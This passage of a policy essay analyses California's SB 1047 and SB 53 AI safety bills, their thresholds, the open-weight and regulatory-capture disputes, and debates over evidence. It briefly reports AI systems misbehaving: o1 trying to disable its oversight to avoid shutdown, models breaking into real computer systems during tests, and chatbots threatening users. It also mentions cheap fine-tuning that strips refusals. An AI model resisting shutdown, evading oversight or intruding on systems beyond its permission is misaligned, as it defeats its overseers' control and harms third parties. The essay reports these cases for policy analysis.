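Research published since the veto supports Newsom's argument better than his message did. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that abilities are spreading quickly from large systems to models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can run on cheap hardware, and that current rules are not ready for this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a developer can reach frontier abilities below a training threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computing power when the model answers questions. *Hardware-Level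 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

But legislators would have struggled to replace the computing threshold, because some of SB 1047's duties began before training, when there is no model to test. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes that training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk, while data on how people use a model may be a good guide but hard to collect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier model or system as one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. That definition is closer to what matters, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping the computing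 threshold as a first screen and adding other rules after training, which seems about right.

Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models. That is a good reason to add a second test or lower the threshold, but not to leave the largest models without any duties. He gave no evidence that the public would relax if the bill passed. Marcus had a similar worry about legislators but still wanted the bill signed.

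### Hospitals, hiring and policing

Newsom's concern with critical decisions and sensitive data is close to what reliability critics have been asking for. They worry about hospitals that trust faulty predictions, employers whose software screens out qualified people, and police who act on bad matches. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor devote a chapter to the failures of predictive AI, which makes what they call life-altering decisions. The committee's analysis of SB 1047 quoted similar principles from the Biden White House, which called for testing systems for discrimination before and after they went into use, and for extra protection in health, work, education, criminal justice and finance.

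For harms like these, the argument about context is very strong. A hiring tool may discriminate because of the applicants it gets, the data it learned from or the employer's cutoff score. No test of the underlying model could reveal all of these causes. In the earlier example of a chatbot that recommends the wrong drug doses, a rule for medical software could have required a trial on real patient records before any nurse relied on the chatbot. SB 1047 would not have required such a trial.

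But the critics wanted binding rules, whereas Newsom was explaining why he had vetoed a bill that would have imposed them. He had signed some narrower laws that month, including one that requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information. That notice is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the information in the message, such as a dose, is correct.

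The critics aren't defending developers either. TechEquity, an advocacy group that the committee also quoted, wants to require developers, vendors and deployers to prove that their tools do no harm. A clinic can test a dosing tool on its own records, but it can't find out what the developer already knows about the model's errors unless someone makes the developer disclose it. Narayanan and Kapoor left bad medical advice out of their argument, so anyone who uses their essay to free developers from responsibility for such advice goes further than they did.

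### The case for checking the model first

O'Keefe (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, published in May, weeks before the committee's analysis. He thought some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. The companies also use safeguards at both levels, and a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes those against weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own.

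SB 1047's supporters started with the model partly because some users would ignore any rule about use. A hospital will follow a rule about medical software, but someone building a chemical weapon is already breaking the law and will ignore a rule about AI. The developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm, and it can't take the model's weights back after publishing them. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to build such weapons and shut down power grids, and that he was asking whether large models should make it easier for them. Mowshowitz made the general claim more strongly: "Danger and ability to cause catastrophic events are absolutely model properties."

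The essay's biological example is a weaker answer to this than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a model can't reliably recognize and refuse a bioterrorist, but testers can still measure how much help the model gives before it is released, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI had run a similar test, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought better than earlier studies that lacked the comparison. They objected that it measured only the search for information, when a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. This is a good reason for harder tests of the model, which their own call for early warning requires.

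Some dangers can also appear before a model has any users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group Newsom set up after the veto, compares AI to biosecurity, where rules cover laboratory research whether or not anybody releases the results. One of its examples is a test in which OpenAI's o1 model believed it would be shut down, and tried to disable the mechanism overseeing it 5 percent of the time. A law about hospitals and employers would not apply to a model still inside the company that developed it. But the report also gives the objection some support, arguing that policymakers need to simulate large-scale use to see how the effects of many individual decisions add up.

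Supporters also argued that SB 1047's heaviest duties fell only on companies that spent more than $100 million training a model, while rules on use would fall on anyone who used AI for something important. Dean Ball, who thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill, feared rules on use even more than the bill. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he warned that American policymakers define "high stakes" so broadly that critical infrastructure includes casinos and ballparks, and that companies with California state contracts already had to document every use of generative AI. Lee shared some of this concern and conceded that rules for finished systems could easily be stricter than SB 1047.

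This is a good argument against a general law on AI use, but a much weaker one against a narrow law. A rule for dosing software would burden the companies that sell it, most of which already deal with medical regulators. A light law on a few developers would not make up for the lack of such a rule, because it would not cover wrong doses.

### What the 2026 break-ins add

In the summer of 2026, models attacked real computer systems during tests, which complicates both sides' arguments. Anthropic's four cases began with a setup mistake, so rules about how companies isolate their tests might have prevented them all.

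The UK institute's case differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, which all concern a model that lacks the information it would need to behave well. Telling the model in this case that its target was a real, unrelated person made no difference. Newer Claude models behaved better, which suggests that some of the safety was in the model, unless they did so only because they suspected a test. The incident was also closer to an accident than to misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said their argument was weaker for accidents.

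SB 1047 focused on the harms for which checking the model makes the most sense. Its release ban would have been hardest to apply to open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was much easier than building safety into the model. Such monitoring could have counted toward reasonable care. A developer that publishes its weights has no accounts to watch, so it would have had to justify the release almost entirely on the basis of the model itself, without knowing who would download it.

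## The dispute over whether the bills favored large companies

SB 1047 put its duties on companies that could spend $100 million training a model, but many opponents thought the bill would help those companies. They called it regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain. This suspicion had already arisen by May 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation. Many people wondered why he did, and Goldman described a fear that AI rules would favor a few developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, over competitors and the public. Shivani Mitra, chief executive of Nous Research, wrote on the petition for a veto that SB 1047 was "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies".

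Opponents thought the bills could favor large companies in two ways. Compliance might cost so much that only rich firms could afford it, or the fear of liability might stop large companies from publishing the open-weight models that small companies build on. The argument about open weights was much stronger.

### The cost of compliance

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that large software companies had "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to pay outside counsel from budgets spent mostly on computing. Mark Lemley agreed, telling Stanford Law School that "the Googles of the world" could set up compliance systems much more easily than a startup could.

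The argument that SB 1047 favored large companies holds only if the bill covered startups. Andreessen Horowitz said that many AI startups, including several it had invested in, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. It also cited three existing models trained with more than 3×10^25 operations as evidence that the bill would soon cover many more companies. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A model trained from scratch was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and no model had yet met both conditions.

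Complying with SB 1047 would have been a greater financial burden for a startup that could spend $100 million training a model than for Google, but it probably would not have put the startup out of business. If the tests, lawyers and audit had cost $2 million a year, they would have added 2 percent to a $100 million training budget, the smallest the bill covered. Startups disagreed about the bill. More than 130 founders signed a letter against it, according to The Markup, while Fortune reported that its supporters included various AI startups and a co-founder of the software company Notion.

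### How liability could discourage open-weight releases

Timothy Lee gave the clearest account of the open-weight problem in July 2024, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Lee expected the next generation to exceed it, and reasoned roughly as follows:

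1. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Brookings put the cost of this at less than $2.50 and the time at 45 minutes.
3. The July text would have required Meta to give reasonable assurance about altered copies as well as its own.
4. Meta's lawyers could not know how a court would read that duty, so they would advise keeping the weights private.
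5. Startups and researchers who can't afford to train a large model would be left with weaker open models, or would have to pay for access to closed ones.

This can happen even if the bill covers no startups. Zoe Lofgren made the same point in her letter for the House Science Committee Democrats, writing that small companies had advanced models only because bigger ones had made them available. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, told an audience of startup founders that open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market. The remarks Lee quoted did not include her view of the bill.

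The August amendments reduced the problem. Lee had doubted that Meta could defend a release by pointing to a model's benefits, but a court applying the new standard of reasonable care could have weighed those benefits. Read literally, the final text's definition of altered copies also left out those that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which may have been a drafting error. This would have given Meta little reassurance, because it would still have had to explain how it tested for the danger of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm.

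Zvi Mowshowitz told Lee that any release the bill stopped should have been stopped. Lee thought this made sense for truly existential risks but was dubious about applying it to more ordinary ones. The two sides therefore had to weigh the value of open weights against a danger they estimated very differently. Capability skeptics had particular reason to object, because restricting a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon burdens startups and researchers without making anyone safer.

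Yann LeCun held an extreme version of this view. He had already warned that regulation could leave a few companies in control of AI, which he considered the most dangerous outcome, according to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*. Lovely quoted his prediction about SB 1047: "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Meta would probably have been fine, since it could have stopped publishing its largest models. But startups could have survived too, by using open models below the threshold and buying access to the rest, although depending more on a few large companies would have hurt them.

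### Li's article and Marcus's reply

Fei-Fei Li combined these arguments in Fortune on 6 August 2024. She was not skeptical of AI's capabilities, and began by saying that AI was more advanced than ever. She thought the bill would most harm the public sector, universities and "little tech". Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her, though Fortune noted that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat.

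Li had written that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for misuse, even though no developer can predict every use. Marcus replied in an open letter that developers would have to guard only against specific critical harms, and only with reasonable safeguards, much as companies had already promised to do. This was a good answer for a company that runs its own model, but a company publishing model weights would still have had to judge whether strangers could use them to cause one of those harms.

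Li's second complaint was that programmers would stop building on open models if the "kill switch" let a developer delete them at any time. Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the duty did not apply once a model had left its developer's control. Wiener intended this, but the bill's wording did not yet make it clear, as Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out four days before Li's article appeared. Li's reading was defensible when she wrote, and Marcus's became clearly correct only when the legislature fixed the wording later that month. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists the fix among the changes Wiener cited as protecting open models. Cloud companies would still have needed the ability to shut down computing, but only for customers using enough of it to train a covered model.

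Marcus wrote that companies able to spend the threshold amount of $100 million were "not exactly 'little-tech'". Because of that threshold, the bill would not have regulated ordinary startups. Li had wrongly described the threshold as a test of computing power or cost, when a model had to meet both. She acknowledged that academic models fell below it, but thought universities would come under the bill if governments gave them much more money.

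Her best example was computer science students, who learn by studying open-weight models. They don't train those models, so a threshold that exempts them doesn't help if Meta stops publishing its models. Marcus did not answer this point, and that omission is the weakest part of his letter.

Marcus also complained that Li had proposed nothing to prevent mass casualties or large cyberattacks. She had called for public investment in AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill, but neither was a plan for preventing such disasters. The complaint was fair because Li never said those dangers were imaginary, which would have excused her from offering a plan.

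### Open-source groups and academics

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more sympathetic to the bill than Li was. He told Goldman that its aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with his company's earlier positions. But he objected that the bill's drafters had pictured only large companies selling products. Public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train models, and he thought their work was essential for understanding the technology and regulating it well. Few such groups could have spent $100 million in 2024, but the final text covered nongovernmental organizations, so a charity that spent that much would have had the same duties as Google.

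Hugging Face, Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI sent legislators a joint letter on 8 August, which Mozilla (2024) published. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, but asked for a clearer standard than "reasonable assurance" and for duties that matched what each developer could feasibly do. They wrote that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no one will type a ransom note on it. A week later, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" and gave the open-source community a seat on the new Board of Frontier Models. At the end of August, Mozilla still thought the bill could seriously harm open source.

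Academics were prominent in the petition for a veto. Three Berkeley computer scientists, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, are listed first on the *Open Letter*, and LeCun signed as a professor at New York University. Gonzalez added that the bill would kill open development, which he called essential for research, "including work on AI safety". But only about 20 of the 228 signatories gave a university affiliation, so the petition is poor evidence of what academics in general thought. Most signatories were founders, executives, engineers or investors, and three worked for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm.

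Faculty, postdocs and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed a separate statement, along with postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber (2024), which opposed the bill, quoted their complaint about the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". The signatories also thought the bill's exemptions for open-weight models would not protect those models for long. Of all the academic objections, theirs most directly combined doubt about the danger of AI with concern for open research.

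### What the large companies' opposition shows

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, as did TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Apple. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. These positions are strong evidence against Mitra's claim that powerful companies were behind the bill.

Large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is limited evidence about how it would have affected competition, because a law can make a market less competitive even if every company in it objects. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million. A company with billions in revenue objects but pays, while a small rival gives up. The large company may still have opposed the rule because it cared more about the money, or about stricter rules to come, than about that rival.

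The companies also had different things to lose. Meta released its model weights for free, so liability for altered copies threatened it most. OpenAI made its money by selling access to closed models and might have gained if Meta had stopped publishing, but it opposed the bill. Anthropic also sold access, and it came round to the bill after winning amendments. That fits the suspicion of regulatory capture better, but it also fits Anthropic's long-standing fear of a catastrophe. In the August amendments, legislators dropped a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and models, which was a clear loss for small companies.

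Large companies were behind some of the warnings on behalf of small ones. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, argued that the bill would "lower access to the field's cutting edge", as quoted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Ben Brooks made a similar case for Stability AI, a smaller company known for its image generator. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) wrote that a bill aimed at the largest companies might accidentally suppress open models. The AI Alliance and Stability AI both had a stake in open models, but Lee reached much the same conclusion as a journalist.

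### Who had money at stake

People on both sides accused each other of acting for money, and some of the ties are on record.

- Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It presented itself as a defender of startups, but Lovely noted that it also had stakes in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board.
- Li's AI startup, worth a billion dollars, had recently received money from Andreessen Horowitz. Lovely pointed out that her Fortune article did not mention this.
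- LeCun worked for Meta throughout the debate. He left to start his own company more than a year later, as Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, described.
- Lofgren had accepted hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture investors, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team, according to Lovely.
- Dan Hendrycks, whose organization sponsored the bill, advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk supported the bill, VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported. Hendrycks's center also received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that worries a great deal about existential risk.
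- Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, by Lovely's count, though both investors belonged to the trade group that opposed the bill.

One signatory of the petition also claimed that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but named none. These ties are a good reason to check what each person said about the bill's text, but they don't show that anyone was wrong. Li's point about students would be just as strong if she had no investors.

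### Critics of corporate power

Groups that campaign against the power of technology companies were mostly not worried that SB 1047 would entrench those companies. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies that power, did not raise the concern in the institute's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*. She praised the bill's focus on preventing harm before products reach the market, but objected that it did nothing about algorithms already affecting workers' pay and patients' access to care. She saw an important role for the states because Congress was stuck.

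Accountable Tech and Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought the veto of SB 1047, not the bill, favored large companies. Kloczko listed SB 1047 among five bills that TechNet had opposed, and accused Newsom of failing to take on corporate power.

Venture investors also talked about concentrated power, but they feared that a new law would create it by burdening the companies they had invested in. Kloczko and Accountable Tech thought a few companies already had too much power and would keep it if nobody regulated them. Khan's remarks fall somewhere between the two, since she wanted more competition and saw open models as a way to get it. A critic of corporate power could reasonably have supported the bill's audits and still worried about its effect on open weights.

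Legislators avoided most of this dispute in SB 53 by leaving out the shutdown requirement and the release ban, so the bill gives a company much less reason to keep its weights private. Encode (2025) stressed that the August 2025 version would apply only to "well-resourced large developers" and would set up CalCompute for universities and startups. So critics made nearly the opposite charge, that SB 53 gave the large companies what they wanted.

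## The demand for stronger evidence and how it shaped SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published five days earlier, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues had made a similar complaint about AI policy in general. They wrote that if policymakers wanted a "highly committal" law, the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law might do more harm than good if policymakers did not clearly understand the risks.

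They cited the fight over SB 1047 as a sign that researchers disagreed about the evidence. They took no position on the bill, and would have struggled to agree on one. Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica had publicly opposed the bill. Arvind Narayanan doubted that anyone could judge a model's safety without knowing how it would be used. Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, had written about extreme AI risks with Bengio and Hinton, two of the bill's best-known supporters.

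### What the 17 researchers proposed

Their list of risks to study included discrimination, scams, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, biological weapons and "extreme risks". They also wanted an early-warning system, in which testers would look for dangerous abilities before a model's release and others would collect reports of actual harm afterwards. They thought the models of 2024 might not be able to cause devastating harm, but they expected much more powerful and risky ones soon. Yann LeCun had told the public nearly the opposite that month, so people could ask for evidence without sharing his view of the technology.

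Their most practical idea was a blueprint that would set out in advance how to respond to possible discoveries. Experts might agree, for example, that if tests showed a model helping untrained people plan a biological attack, its developer would have to restrict access to it. People could agree on that response even if they disagreed about whether tests would ever show this.

Bommasani and colleagues did not define their evidentiary standard or say which laws were highly committal. SB 1047 contained both a ban on release, which clearly is highly committal, and a duty to publish test results, which probably isn't. They favored transparency in general and thought a register of capable models might help, but left what companies should report, and to whom, for further study.

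### How marginal risk works

The 17 researchers wanted studies to measure AI's marginal, or added, risk by comparing it with existing technologies such as search engines. Suppose researchers ask 200 people with no scientific training to plan an attack with a toxic chemical. Half can use only the internet, and eight of them produce a plan that experts think would work. The other half can also use a chatbot, and 11 of them produce such a plan. The chatbot's marginal contribution is three successful plans per hundred people, so reporting only the 11 successes would greatly exaggerate its effect.

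If each of the next four models adds another three successes, each will look only slightly worse than the one before, but the total will have risen from eight with the internet alone to 23. Researchers who compare each new model only with its predecessor could therefore miss a large change.

Some present harms also need a different comparison from a search engine. Measuring whether hiring software makes discrimination worse, for example, would mean comparing it with the recruiters it replaces, who may be biased too. SB 1047's definition of critical harm already included a version of this test. The researchers complained that nobody had done enough of the measuring.

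### Why Narayanan and Kapoor rejected extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also objected to one kind of evidence that safety advocates often cited. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (later renamed AI as Normal Technology), argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They did not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they thought a democratic state that restricts people's freedom must be able to give reasons, and they knew of only three ways a forecaster could supply them.

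1. **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. People have tried comparing it with the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.
2. **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
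3. **The forecaster's own judgment.** This leaves the public relying on the forecaster's track record.

In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among people with a proven record of forecasting other events was 0.38 percent. Estimates from AI experts toward the high end of their group were at least 100 times those from forecasters toward the low end of theirs.

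Track records can't settle who is right about the risk of extinction, because someone who predicts elections well may still be wildly wrong about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better.

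Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible" and reject restrictions on AI development, which they thought would probably increase the danger. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The reader was right. Narayanan and Kapoor give their best answer in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This principle is reasonable but political, and someone who fears an irreversible disaster may put the burden on developers instead.

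Their argument is much stronger against a call to halt AI development than against SB 1047. The bill required no estimate of extinction risk, and its damage threshold was $500 million. For cyberattacks, at least, there are plenty of past cases to learn from. By their own test, whistleblower protection would be worth having even if catastrophic risk were negligible, since employees could use it to correct false alarms as well as raise real ones. The yearly audits would be harder to justify in that case, because they would cost money and find very little.

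### The reply that waiting can prevent the proof

Early the next year, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) responded to the call for a high evidentiary standard in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the existing evidence gives a skewed picture, partly because companies choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. The researchers also warned against taking comfort from a clean record, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

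Lawyers can make the gap worse. Casper and colleagues quoted legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a design's dangers in an email, an opponent may later show it to a jury. They also cited Ford's crash tests on the Pinto, which Marcus had used to argue for SB 1047. If companies have reason not to write down what they know, a government that waits for them to produce evidence may wait a long time.

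Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accepted that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they thought it was a reason to adopt process regulation immediately. They listed 15 process measures, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute for AI safety.

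SB 1047 combined substantive and process rules. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was substantive, while the requirements for published protocols, test records, audits and incident reports were mostly process rules. A legislator who accepted both the researchers' high standard of evidence and Casper's distinction could have dropped the ban and kept nearly everything else.

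Casper and colleagues were less persuasive on cost. They called the harm from a little unnecessary paperwork negligible compared with the large-scale risks of AI, but people disagreed about how large those risks were. Registering a model is cheap, but paying independent experts to assess it and then monitoring its use costs much more. They replied that leading developers had already promised the most burdensome measures, which is a fair answer for those companies but not for every later competitor.

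They also set a passage from a letter against SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress beside old arguments for delaying action on tobacco and climate change, and invited readers to guess which was which. The resemblance is striking, but the comparison is unfair to Lofgren. The tobacco quotation dates from 1965, a year after the U.S. Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas Lofgren was right in 2024 that there was no evidence AI had caused mass casualties.

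Their complaint about conflicts of interest was stronger. Five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI laws might affect, but the statement listed only their university posts. Joelle Pineau, for example, was Meta's vice president for AI research while Meta was campaigning against SB 1047. A note in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Readers should have had this information, though the researchers were also asking AI companies to disclose much more than they already did.

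### How the expert group widened the meaning of evidence

After the veto, Li was one of three leaders of the expert group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Rishi Bommasani, the statement's first author, was one of the report's two lead writers. The group also drew on people beyond the bill's opponents. Deborah Raji, the auditing researcher, helped write the report, and Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Narayanan reviewed a draft. The group did not argue for or against any particular bill.

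The California Report on Frontier AI Policy kept the idea of marginal risk but accepted a much broader range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. The working group argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. The analogy is limited because physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands future AI, but it does show that a legislature can sometimes act sensibly before harm occurs.

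The internet was a closer comparison. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak computer security in the 1970s, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, its flaws were too deeply built in to remove easily. The group concluded that governments sometimes have only a short time to act before problems become hard to fix. Some commenters on its draft complained that the examples left out failed policies. A skeptic would also want examples of laws that guarded against dangers that never arrived.

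The group responded to weak evidence by proposing laws to gather more, much as Casper and colleagues had recommended. Under the motto "trust but verify", it argued that companies know the most about their models, so the state should require them to publish what they know and outsiders should then check it. Outside researchers often risk losing their accounts, or even being sued, because companies' terms of service forbid many of the tests that reveal a model's dangers. The group supported giving them legal protection, known as a safe harbor, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in a 2024 letter.

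In July 2025, all 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement published an article in the journal *Science* with three leaders of the expert group. Explaining the article in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said that people had used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance" in the past, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it would not paralyze governments. The group wanted companies to be more open about how they reduce risks, and governments to encourage outside testing before release and protect independent researchers. The 17 had also asked for transparency in 2024, but their main warning then was about laws that ran ahead of the evidence. In 2025 they also warned about governments that did too little while waiting for it.

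### What SB 53 took from the experts

*What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, listed three main provisions of SB 53 that drew on the expert group's recommendations: published safety plans and risk evaluations, incident reports, and protection for employees who reveal critical risks. It also noted that SB 53 would create no new liability for harm caused by AI. The comparison below uses the law as Newsom signed it.

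| What the expert group favored | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety and security practices | Requires this of large developers, who choose the contents |
| Publishing tests done before release | Requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Independent evaluation | Requires large developers to describe any use of outside evaluators, but not to use them |
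| Legal protection for outside researchers | Nothing |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Covers employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors |
| Reporting of incidents | Requires it, under a narrow definition |
| Disclosing where training data came from and how people use models | Nothing, though another California law covers training data |
| Thresholds that look beyond computing power and company size | Uses computing power and revenue |

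The most important omission from SB 53 was independent evaluation. The group had argued that thousands of outsiders would notice problems that a company's own staff or contractors would miss, and that the public had more reason to trust people with no financial ties to the developer. Legislators dropped the planned audits and passed SB 53 six weeks after the Science article appeared. They had some reason for caution, since commenters on the group's draft had described outside evaluation as immature and lacking agreed standards. But the audits would not have begun until 2030, which would have given evaluators more than four years to develop standards.

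Without audits or protected research, whistleblowers and the attorney general do most of the verification. SB 53 followed one of the group's suggestions by letting employees report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. The group had also discussed covering contractors despite the added cost, but the law does not give them this protection.

The incident rules show how the experts' advice could limit the evidence SB 53 collects. The group recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, because too many reports can hide the important ones. Wiener's release listed loss of control over a model as an example of what companies would have to report, but the final text leaves out most cases in which nobody is hurt. Aviation regulators learn a lot from such incidents, and the group noted that other industries report near misses. SB 53 will therefore collect little of the evidence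 that might warn of a disaster.

SB 53's revenue test also departs from the experts' advice. They warned against thresholds based on a company's size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built an influential model. But they accepted that a size test could make sense if legislators wanted to protect startups, which was one of SB 53's aims. They thought computing power should serve at most as a first filter to identify developers who needed closer scrutiny. SB 53 follows this advice only in part, because its second filter is revenue, which doesn't measure what a model can do.

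By a rough count, SB 53 adopts about half of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues proposed. It has no register of models, no records of computing power and, unlike SB 1047, no rule telling courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. SB 53 also contains a weaker form of the 2024 statement's blueprint. Each large developer must publish how it will identify dangerous abilities and what it will do about them, but it decides this itself, whereas the researchers had wanted people with different views to decide together.

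### Where these authors stand in 2026

Some of the missing evidence has emerged since SB 53 passed. Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Models had begun to show early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. The break-ins during tests happened a few months later.

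Narayanan and Kapoor have not moved toward restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI could transform society as electricity and the internet did without becoming anything like a separate species. They wanted policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. In 2026 they answered a critic who accepted much of their account of the economy but thought that cyberattacks and biological weapons made AI an exception. The critic favored extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Institute, they described the drawbacks of such measures and proposed ways to build resilience without them. They acknowledged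 that governments had been reluctant to fund resilience, which is a serious difficulty because unfunded defenses cannot replace even clumsy restrictions.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Bommasani to found STABL, a nonprofit research organization. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on the technology. A drug that AI helps to discover quickly, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials. They conclude that researchers should look for ways to make trials faster, and they disagree both with people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and with those who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They grant that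 slowing AI can provide valuable time.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research, and they want early warning of it. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues have tested whether AI agents can conduct open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. These tests provide the sort of evidence their 2024 statement asked for, and the researchers plan to repeat them as models improve.

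They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that still work when an attacker has one. Training models to behave as intended, known as alignment, would be only one of those defenses. For California, this would mean work that neither bill required, such as securing the computer systems that run its power grid and hospitals.

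## How the critics received SB 53 and what the law has done

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, left out the release ban, shutdown duty and yearly audits that had made SB 1047 so contentious. The remaining opponents mostly objected to a state regulating AI models at all. A newer complaint, from people who wanted regulation, was that the law required too little of the companies. A little over six months after the law took effect, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

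### Support and opposition when the law passed

*California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company Andrew Ng founded, collected the main industry reactions. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said lawmakers should target harmful uses through consumer protection and similar laws, "not dictate how technologists build technology". He also thought SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage. That objection was weaker than in 2024, because the law's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue.

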